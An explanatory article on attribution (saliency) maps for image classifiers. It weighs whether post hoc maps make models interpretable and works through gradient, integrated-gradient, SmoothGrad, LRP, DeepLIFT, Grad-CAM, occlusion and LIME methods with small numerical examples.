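# Attribution maps for image classifiers: whether they make a model more interpretable, and the tests of their reliability

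## What attribution maps report, and why that might make a model more interpretable

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky". An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region of a picture by how much it mattered to the classifier's output for that picture. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap. Attribution maps became popular in the 2010s along with deep neural networks, classifiers that pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic and are accurate but very hard to follow step by step. The hope is that a doctor or an engineer can use the map to see whether the classifier relied on the tumour or the animal, or on something in the background. Researchers disagree about how well the maps can show this, partly because they disagree about what the scores mean.

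An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. For example, a 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the numbers that define the function, called weights, until most of the answers are right. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the attribution problem for an input of N values and one chosen class, usually the correct one, as finding N numbers that give each value's contribution to that class's score, and arranging them in the shape of the image.

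### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much a pixel mattered" can mean at least two things, which a simple function can illustrate. If f = 2a - b + 0.5c, with a = 3, b = 4 and c = 0, the output is 6 - 4 + 0 = 2.

The sensitivity of f to a feature is the rate at which f changes as that feature changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. For a linear function, they are the weights. The contribution of a feature is the part of the output it accounts for, relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. For a linear function with a baseline of all zeros, each feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

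| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 4 | -1 | -4 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, which is the output for this input minus the output for the baseline (here 0). This property is called completeness. The sensitivities add up to 1.5, which has no particular meaning. Feature c has a sensitivity because raising it would raise f, but at its present value it contributes nothing. The signs matter too, because a map of only the size of each contribution (6, 4 and 0) would not show that b had pulled the output down.

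Ancona and colleagues model an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. If the investor puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the total and the second contributes 10,000. But each extra unit of money adds 10 to the total if it goes into the second investment, compared with 1.05 if it goes into the first. An investor deciding what to change needs these sensitivities, rather than the contributions needed to explain the total.

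Contributions also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the same function at the same input gives 4, -3 and -0.5, so c's contribution is now negative. Choosing a baseline is difficult for photographs, because a black pixel may be part of a black dog rather than a missing part of the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want anyone who publishes a heatmap to state the baseline and the other choices behind it.

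The terms "local" and "global" can be confusing because papers apply them to these two quantities in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local", because they describe tiny changes around one input, and contributions "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead calls a linear model's coefficients the global attribution, because they hold for every input, and the coefficients times the input values the local attribution.

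The distinction also holds in a neural network, but there the gradient changes with the input. The forum overview *Interpretability in ML* illustrates this with handwritten digits. It first shows a trained linear classifier's weights for the digit 0 as an image, which is a rough ring with a blank centre and is the same for every input. It then shows the gradient of a trained neural network's logit for "3" as an image, which differs from one handwritten 3 to another.

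A plain gradient measures sensitivity, even where people read it as contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested this on a regression problem in which three features had linear effects. The gradient gave each of the three a score close to one throughout. These scores describe how the model responds to changes in a feature, but not how much the feature added to a given prediction. No other method can fully provide both measures in one map. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map can satisfy both completeness and even a weak version of the sensitivity requirement.

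### The comparative claim

The case for attribution maps as an aid to interpretability is that, of two otherwise similar models, the one that reports each input feature's contribution is more interpretable. This is more or less obvious for f above, but "reports" can describe two quite different situations.

A linear model calculates contributions as part of producing its output, which in the example is the sum of the products 6, -4 and 0. Engineers have built some image classifiers that add up evidence from parts of the picture in a similar way. An ordinary deep network needs a separate procedure, run after training (post hoc), which doesn't change the network's answer. The "two models" in the comparison are then the same model with and without a map, so any gain must come from the map. Restricting a model's form so that it calculates contributions itself may reduce its accuracy, and then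 the two models are not alike in other respects.

"Interpretable" needs pinning down as well. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, and they treat attribution as the narrower job of dividing up a single prediction. On that definition a map computed afterwards cannot make a model more interpretable at all, because it leaves the structure as it was. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, has a looser pair of definitions. A model is interpretable to people who can understand it well enough, and explainable to them if it comes with a method that puts them in a position to understand why it decided as it did. The comparative claim, applied to post hoc maps, is only worth arguing about in something like this second sense. It then needs three premises:

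1. The scores depend on this model, and would differ for a model that had learned something else.
2. The scores track what changes the model's output.
3. A person can use the scores for some stated task, such as predicting the model's errors or noticing that it relies on the wrong thing.

The premises are not independent. A method that ignores the learned weights cannot track the output, because two classifiers that respond to different parts of an image need different maps. This may happen in practice, since Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights. The reverse does not hold, because a map can vary with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Correct scores can also be useless to a reader. The weights of the linear digit classifier mean very little as a column of 784 numbers, and a reader can see the ring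 only when they are displayed as a picture.

The premises require different kinds of evidence. Randomizing the weights tests whether the scores depend on the model. Deleting highlighted pixels, or planting a feature the model is known to use, tests whether the scores reflect what the output depends on. Only studies of people doing a task can settle the last premise. Good results in those studies would not show that the scores are correct, because people can be satisfied with a wrong map.

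That last possibility is why researchers separate faithfulness from plausibility. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see. Fleisher retells a well-known example of a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which happened to appear in the training photographs of wolves. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, which would look wrong to a person. If the map highlighted the animal's face instead, it would look right but hide the fault it was supposed to reveal. A map's looking sensible is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

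### Can an explanation made afterwards count?

The distinction between building a model that people can follow and explaining one afterwards goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). The paper divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure comes with guarantees. Saliency maps are post hoc explanations. They may convey something useful without showing how the model works, and producing them does not require giving up accuracy.

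Lipton also criticizes linear models. No one can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and its weights can be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. So even an exact list of contributions from a transparent model can be misleading. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton adds a warning that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. He also asks anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to fix a clear objective and provide evidence that the explanation meets it. This is why the third premise includes the phrase "for some stated task", since an explanation can't be tested without one.

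Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes much further and argues that people should not rely on post hoc explanations at all where the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same model and would make the original unnecessary, so any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, with no sign of which cases those are. Worse, an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs and still get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race might predict nearly the same outcomes. "Predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then accurately summarize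 the predictions but misstate how the first model computes them.

This argument works against explanations as Rudin defines them, which are separate models meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. An attribution map for one image has a more limited scope, so it can be incomplete without being false. The contributions 6, -4 and 0, for example, are exactly right for f at that input and baseline, but nobody could rebuild f from them, because c's contribution of 0 does not reveal its weight.

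Rudin's other complaint, that explanations are incomplete, applies directly to saliency maps, which show which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin prints maps of one photograph for two classes, Siberian husky and transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Maps this similar can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Most demonstrations show a map only for the correct class, so readers can't make this comparison.

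Rudin proposes instead using models that are interpretable from the start. Her case is strong for predicting rearrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. The case is harder to make for images, because Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much more difficult to define there. She maintains, though, that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

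In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe a general dilemma: explanations of deep networks are either too complicated to use or false. They suggest one way out, which is to say that explanations must be true, but not everything that helps people understand has to be. A person can learn from a simplified model while knowing where it goes wrong.

Fleisher defends post hoc explanations by comparing them to idealized scientific models. He is answering the objection that these explanations compute a different function from the original model and match it imperfectly, so they probably give no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that they have both defects, but argues that scientific models have the same defects and people learn from them all the time. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet a student who learns it understands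 gases better. The falsehood even helps, because setting the interactions to zero shows that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Fleisher sees the same thing in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, it exaggerates how little those parts mattered, but the viewer still learns which parts made little difference.

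The analogy holds only partly, because physicists know when the gas law fails (at high pressure, for instance), while users of a heatmap rarely know when it will mislead them. Fleisher admits that a simple explanation can also be a mistake, that explanation methods often disagree with one another, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He concludes only that no objection in principle rules the methods out.

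Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a useful idealization from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres while those from farms travelled much further, so it blamed farms too much. Sullivan borrows from philosophy of science the rule that a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result, and she finds that the leading feature-importance methods often break it. This criticism is more useful than the complaint that explanations are never perfectly accurate, because it gives a way to tell which errors matter. For example, a map does no harm by dimming an irrelevant patch of sky too much, but it misleads if it dims snow that the classifier relied on.

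*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares explanations of models with the reasons human experts give for their decisions. Experts decide well, but the reasons they give afterwards often do not match how they decided. Studies of chess players, for example, found that their attention diverged from the reasoning they reported. People trust experts anyway because of their record, and Oh argues that post hoc explanations of scientific models can earn trust in a similar way, provided researchers state the limits of each explanation and check what it suggests against evidence. However, a doctor's good record of diagnoses is only weak evidence that the reasons given for them are accurate. Likewise, a classifier's accuracy does not show that its heatmap is reliable, so the map needs its own record. Oh's defence assumes such a record, since it explicitly excludes methods that do no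 better than assigning scores at random, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given map does better than that.

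## Maps computed from gradients and from altered gradients

Many of the maps tested this way start from the gradient of a class's logit, which neural network software computes in two passes. In the forward pass, each layer computes its numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's, ending with one logit per class. The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from one class's logit and goes back through the layers to the pixels, multiplying at each layer by the rate at which that layer's output changes with its input. Some of the methods below use this gradient unchanged, and others alter the multiplication in the backward pass.

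### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class's logit, S. In a linear classifier, the size of each pixel's weight would give the ranking. A deep network is not linear, but for very small changes to a given image x it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in the place of the weights. They therefore scored each pixel i by the size of its gradient:

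score of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Each pixel in a colour photograph has three values, for red, green and blue, and so has three gradients. The map shows the largest of the three in absolute value. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues expected high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, where programs must draw a box around the object. They used the highest-scoring 5% of pixels to learn the object's colours, separated it from the background by colour, and boxed the result. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from class labels, without boxes. The map therefore carries information about where the object is. However, the colour step also contributed to the result, and locating the object doesn't show that the classifier relied on it.

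### Gradient times input, and saturation

The plain gradient measures sensitivity. To get something closer to a contribution, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied each gradient by the pixel's own value:

score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, the product of a pixel's value and its gradient is exactly the pixel's contribution relative to a baseline of zeros. For a network, it estimates how far the logit would fall if the pixel went to zero, assuming the logit kept changing at its present rate. The maps look sharper than plain gradients. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the image creates an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

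The assumption of a constant rate often fails. A ReLU, the operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, is enough to break it. Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

At x = 0 the output is 1 - 1 = 0. It rises with x until both reach 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, all of it due to x, the only input. But the function is flat there, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. This flattening is called saturation. A classifier may saturate when it has more than enough evidence for a class, and the gradient is then small or zero for the evidence that determined the classification.

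Deleting features one at a time can also miss features that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output saturates once their sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough to saturate the output. The paper also shows that gradient times input can jump at the threshold of a ReLU. When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output of ReLU(x - 10) rises only from 0 to 0.01, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01.

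### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at the gradient along a whole path instead of at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. It averages each pixel's gradient over the journey and multiplies the average by the distance that pixel has travelled:

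score of pixel i = (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x - x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in output.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and to use more points if they do not.

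They arrived at the method by way of axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. Their reason was that they could find no experiment that told a bad map apart from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the image. Integrated gradients has these properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to S(x) - S(x′), because adding up rate times distance along a path gives the total change.
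- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one value and the outputs differ too, that value gets a score other than zero. A value that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their layers differ.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
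- Symmetry: two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and their values are equal, both in the image and in the baseline.

The plain gradient fails the first half of sensitivity, as the saturated example shows.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies their axioms. They claimed that any method satisfying the axioms other than symmetry must add up gradients along some path from baseline to image, and that only the straight line always preserves symmetry. Other researchers then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument with four new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness,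 a zero score for ignored inputs, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. Sarpong and Commey accept that this strengthens the case for the method, but they note that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The axioms still leave room for dispute. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. A rival method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". The axioms also cannot show that a map is useful to anyone, because they describe the method's arithmetic, and integrated gradients satisfies them on a network with random weights as well as a trained one.

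### Choosing the baseline

The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ - x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. With the usual black baseline, a black ball on a white background scores zero even if the classifier used the ball to recognize the picture. Gradient times input has the same problem because it implicitly uses a baseline of zeros.

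Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is close to zero, so that the contributions roughly account for the whole output. A low score is not enough, because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline for an image of an elephant, the map would contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to carry no signal, a condition that both a black image and random noise meet. They prefer black partly for an aesthetic reason, which is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

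Changing the baseline can greatly change the result. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a half. From (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are valid. The baseline of (0, 0) divides up the effect of having both inputs, while (1, 0) gives the effect of adding the second input when the first is already there.

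A user therefore has to decide which comparison the map should show. Images of handwritten digits have a black background, so a black baseline has a clear meaning. Photographs have no standard background, so one option is to average the scores over many baselines, usually other images from the data. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a guide to software for making such maps, describes versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (explained below) that do this. Their scores divide up the difference between the output for the image being explained and the average output over the baselines. The result then depends on which collection of images the user averages over, rather than on one arbitrary image.

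### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the image that its value at any single point means little. To support the second explanation, they tracked one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph too slightly for a person to see. The gradient varied widely, although the network classified every version correctly.

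Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and average the n gradient maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + ... + M(x + noiseₙ)]

where M is the plain gradient map. On Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little further difference. The same averaging works with any other gradient-based map. Adding noise to the images during training sharpens the maps too, but that produces a different model.

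The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged that its highlights stayed on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare with. Their inspection is evidence that the maps look plausible, but it cannot rule out their own first explanation, under which smoothing would remove real information.

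SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either. At x = 2 in the example above, noisy copies that stay above 1 all have a gradient of 0, so their average gradient is also 0. The noise can also push a nearly white or nearly black pixel outside the range of possible values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to an estimated 12.6% of the remaining speckle to these impossible images.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

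Two older methods change how the backward pass handles ReLUs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show what in an image activates a particular unit. DeconvNet runs the network in reverse, from that unit back to an image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs.

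In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. DeconvNet relies on a record of where those largest activations were, and without it the method failed to produce recognizable pictures of the higher layers. They replaced DeconvNet with guided backpropagation, which combines the DeconvNet rule with the gradient rule.

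Let R be the value that arrives at a ReLU from the layer above during the backward pass, and let a be the ReLU's activation in the forward pass. Each rule either passes R on or replaces it with zero. The last column shows what each rule passes on when the values (2, -3, 1) arrive at three ReLUs with activations (1, 0.5, 0).

| Rule | Passes R on if | Values passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a > 0 | (2, -3, 0) |
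| DeconvNet | R > 0 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 | (2, 0, 0) |

The gradient rule blocks the third value because that ReLU was off, so a tiny change to its input would have no effect. DeconvNet lets the third value through but blocks the -3. A value of -3 means raising this unit would lower the output. Both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation block negative values at every layer, which discards evidence against the class.

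As a result, they can miss an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) - 1 - ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it one for one. Yet both methods give x₂ a score of zero, because the value passed back to its ReLU is negative.

Guided backpropagation was popular because its maps are crisp. Springenberg and colleagues judged them much clearer than those of the plain gradient or DeconvNet, and this clarity may be useful for showing what activates a unit. The maps are less convincing as explanations of a classifier's choice. Smilkov and colleagues mapped two classes in photographs that contained both, such as a cat and a dog, and guided backpropagation seemed to distinguish the classes less well than the other methods they compared. Its maps are also among those that Adebayo and colleagues found nearly unchanged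 when the model's weights were randomized.

### Sharing out the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, treats the logit as a quantity to divide up. The chosen class's output unit starts with "relevance" equal to its logit, and every other output unit starts with none. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

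relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ) / (total input to j) × relevance of j

Here aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j, and the total input includes j's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its inputs. A lower unit that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from them, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. If a unit receives 6 from one input and -4 from another, its total input is 2, and a relevance of 2 splits into 6 and -4. One share can therefore be larger than the relevance being divided, with a negative share to balance it. ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent division by a total near zero.

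This procedure is defined without gradients, but Ancona and colleagues prove that if every nonlinear operation in the network is a ReLU, ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided ε is small enough to ignore. When a ReLU is on, its output equals its total input, so the division at one layer cancels the activation carried down from the layer above. This leaves the pixel's value times the weights along each route, which is gradient times input. When a ReLU is off, both methods pass nothing through it. So ε-LRP also has the saturation problem in these networks, and it gives x a score of 0 at x = 2 in the example above.

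With other operations, the two methods give different maps, because ε-LRP in effect replaces each operation's gradient with its output divided by its input. The sigmoid function, for instance, outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful maps for networks built from sigmoids.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced and refined in two papers, instead divides the change in the network's output among the inputs. It runs the network on the image and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much each activation changes between the two. Under its standard "Rescale" rule, the backward pass multiplies at each ReLU by the change in output divided by the change in input, instead of by the gradient. In the saturated example, the ReLU's input falls from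 1 to -1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is -1/-2 = 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives a contribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same contribution, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good, fast approximation to integrated gradients, but that it failed in networks that multiply activations together, where its scores may not add up to the change in output. They also proved that DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros equals ε-LRP if the network has no biases and each nonlinear operation turns 0 into 0, as a ReLU does. In a ReLU network without biases, both methods reduce to gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does too, because brightening an image evenly from black never switches a ReLU on or off in such a network, so the gradient stays the same along the path. Most real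 networks have biases, so the maps differ in practice, though often less than the descriptions of the methods suggest.

DeepLIFT is fast, but it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The function on which guided backpropagation failed can also be written as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ - 1) - ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and -0.5 for the original form and 2 and -1 for this one. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which is right. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 for both forms. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism of LRP, but it cannot apply to ε-LRP where that method equals gradient times input, because gradient times input depends only on the function.

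### From scores to a picture

Each of these methods produces a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph. Someone then has to turn those numbers into colours to make a heatmap.

To draw the map, each pixel's three color-channel scores must first be combined into one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar and colleagues added the three scores in their 2016 paper. If a pixel's scores are 0.5, -0.4 and -0.1, taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5 and adding gives 0, so the same pixel is bright in one map and blank in the other.

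Maps also differ in how they treat the sign of each score. An absolute map shows only the score's size, a signed map uses two colours, and some published pictures leave out negative scores entirely. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the standard collection are always white on black, so a positive gradient is consistently evidence for the class. A ball in a photograph may be lighter or darker than its background, and the sign of the gradient flips between the two cases although the ball matters equally in both. For photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. Ancona and colleagues also found that the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output of Inception v3, which is another reason to treat signs with caution.

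But dropping the signs can hide important information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and drew positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were green and their interiors red, and they concluded that the network focused on the boundary. An absolute map would have highlighted the whole lesion. Scores of (6, -4, 0) and (-6, 4, 0) are opposite explanations, but their absolute maps are identical. The result of any test that compares two maps, such as those from a trained network and a randomized one, can therefore depend on whether the signs were kept.

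The last step is to fit the scores to a colour scale, usually by stretching them to run from 0 to 1. This hides their overall size, so a map whose largest score is 0.001 can look as intense as one whose largest score is 10. A few extreme pixels can also leave everything else almost black. Smilkov and colleagues avoided this by capping the scores at the 99th percentile, which treats the top 1% of pixels as equal. Some programs also lay the map over the photograph or multiply the two, so the viewer sees the outline of the object whether or not the scores follow it.

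The older methods remain standard points of comparison in current research, though this is little evidence of how often engineers or doctors use them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) tested new methods against integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and LRP, among others, on two long-established photograph classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. On VGG16, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in about 88% of images for guided backpropagation and 80% for integrated gradients, which may help explain why researchers still use guided backpropagation despite criticism of it.

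For LRP they used a newer rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, so the proof that LRP reduces to gradient times input does not apply to it. They chose between signed and absolute maps by trying both on 50 validation images. For LRP at the first layer, they selected signed maps for VGG16 and absolute maps for ResNet18.

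## Maps computed from image regions, and models that add up their own evidence

The maps described so far give every pixel a score. Other methods score regions, either from the activations of a late layer or by altering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. A few image classifiers need no separate attribution method because they compute each logit by adding up scores for parts of the image.

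### Grad-CAM

Most of the classifiers in the previous section are convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. A feature map is a grid of activations that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. The patterns are simple in early layers (edges, for example) and closer to parts of objects in late ones. The final layers before the output usually discard position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore took their maps from the last convolutional layer, which still has both object parts and positions. For a class with logit S, the method has three steps:

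1. Compute the gradient of S at every position of every feature map A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ in that layer.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average for feature map k is its weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results position by position, and apply a ReLU.

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + ... + αₙAₙ)

The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer in VGG-16 has a 14-by-14 grid, which gives only 196 scores, stretched to the size of the photograph. It can pick out a cat, but it can't show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. The ReLU also removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because maps without it sometimes spread beyond the object. They recover the opposing evidence in a separate map by reversing the sign of the gradients.

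Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with a guided backpropagation map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM limits the map for the cat's class to the cat, and guided backpropagation adds the cat's stripes. But guided backpropagation barely depends on the classifier's weights, so the stripes are weaker evidence about the classifier than they appear to be.

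Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (agreement in how two maps order the pixels, from -1 to 1) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Both Grad-CAM methods were more faithful than guided backpropagation by this measure, but the agreement was still weak.

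They also used the maps to find a fault in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in web photographs. The network reached only 82% accuracy on new images, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after they added female doctors and male nurses. The maps helped them identify the problem, but they could also have found it by counting the men and women in the training photographs.

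A more serious problem is that the averaging in step 2 can give a position that doesn't affect the logit a higher score than one that does. Suppose a feature map has two positions with activations 1 and 3, and the rest of the network multiplies the first by 2 and doesn't use the second. The logit is 2, and the gradients are 2 and 0. Their average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the first position a score of 1 and the second a score of 3.

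Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in a realistic network. They trained a version of VGG-16 with some connections fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The right class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87% of test images. They then made 200 images, each with one animal in the part that could affect the output and another of the same kind in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM put about 22% of the map's total strength (its Euclidean norm) in that strip, and six related methods put between 18% and 56% there.

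A variant called HiResCAM put nothing in the strip, because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient. In the two-position example, it correctly gives 2 and 0. However, HiResCAM also left the bottom 61% of each picture blank, far more than the dead 24%. Each position in a late layer receives information from pixels well outside the block it covers on the heatmap, so even a correct score only roughly locates the evidence in the photograph.

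### Covering, greying out and masking

Covering a region of an image is a more direct way to test whether it matters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus used this method, called occlusion, by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball remained in view, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest late feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel, so a strong activation does not prove that the output depends on it.

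Occlusion works with any classifier, since it needs only the outputs. It is slow, because each position of the square requires a new forward pass. It can also miss evidence that is present twice, as in the two-input example of the previous section.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which covers many regions at once. LIME divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of them, and records the class's probability for each altered image. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which segments are visible, giving more weight to altered images close to the original. Each segment's score is its coefficient in this model. To keep the explanation readable, LIME uses only a limited number of segments, ten in the paper's photograph example.

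Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of segments can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere in the image. And if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even near the image, a linear model can't match it. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered images and showing that figure with the explanation.

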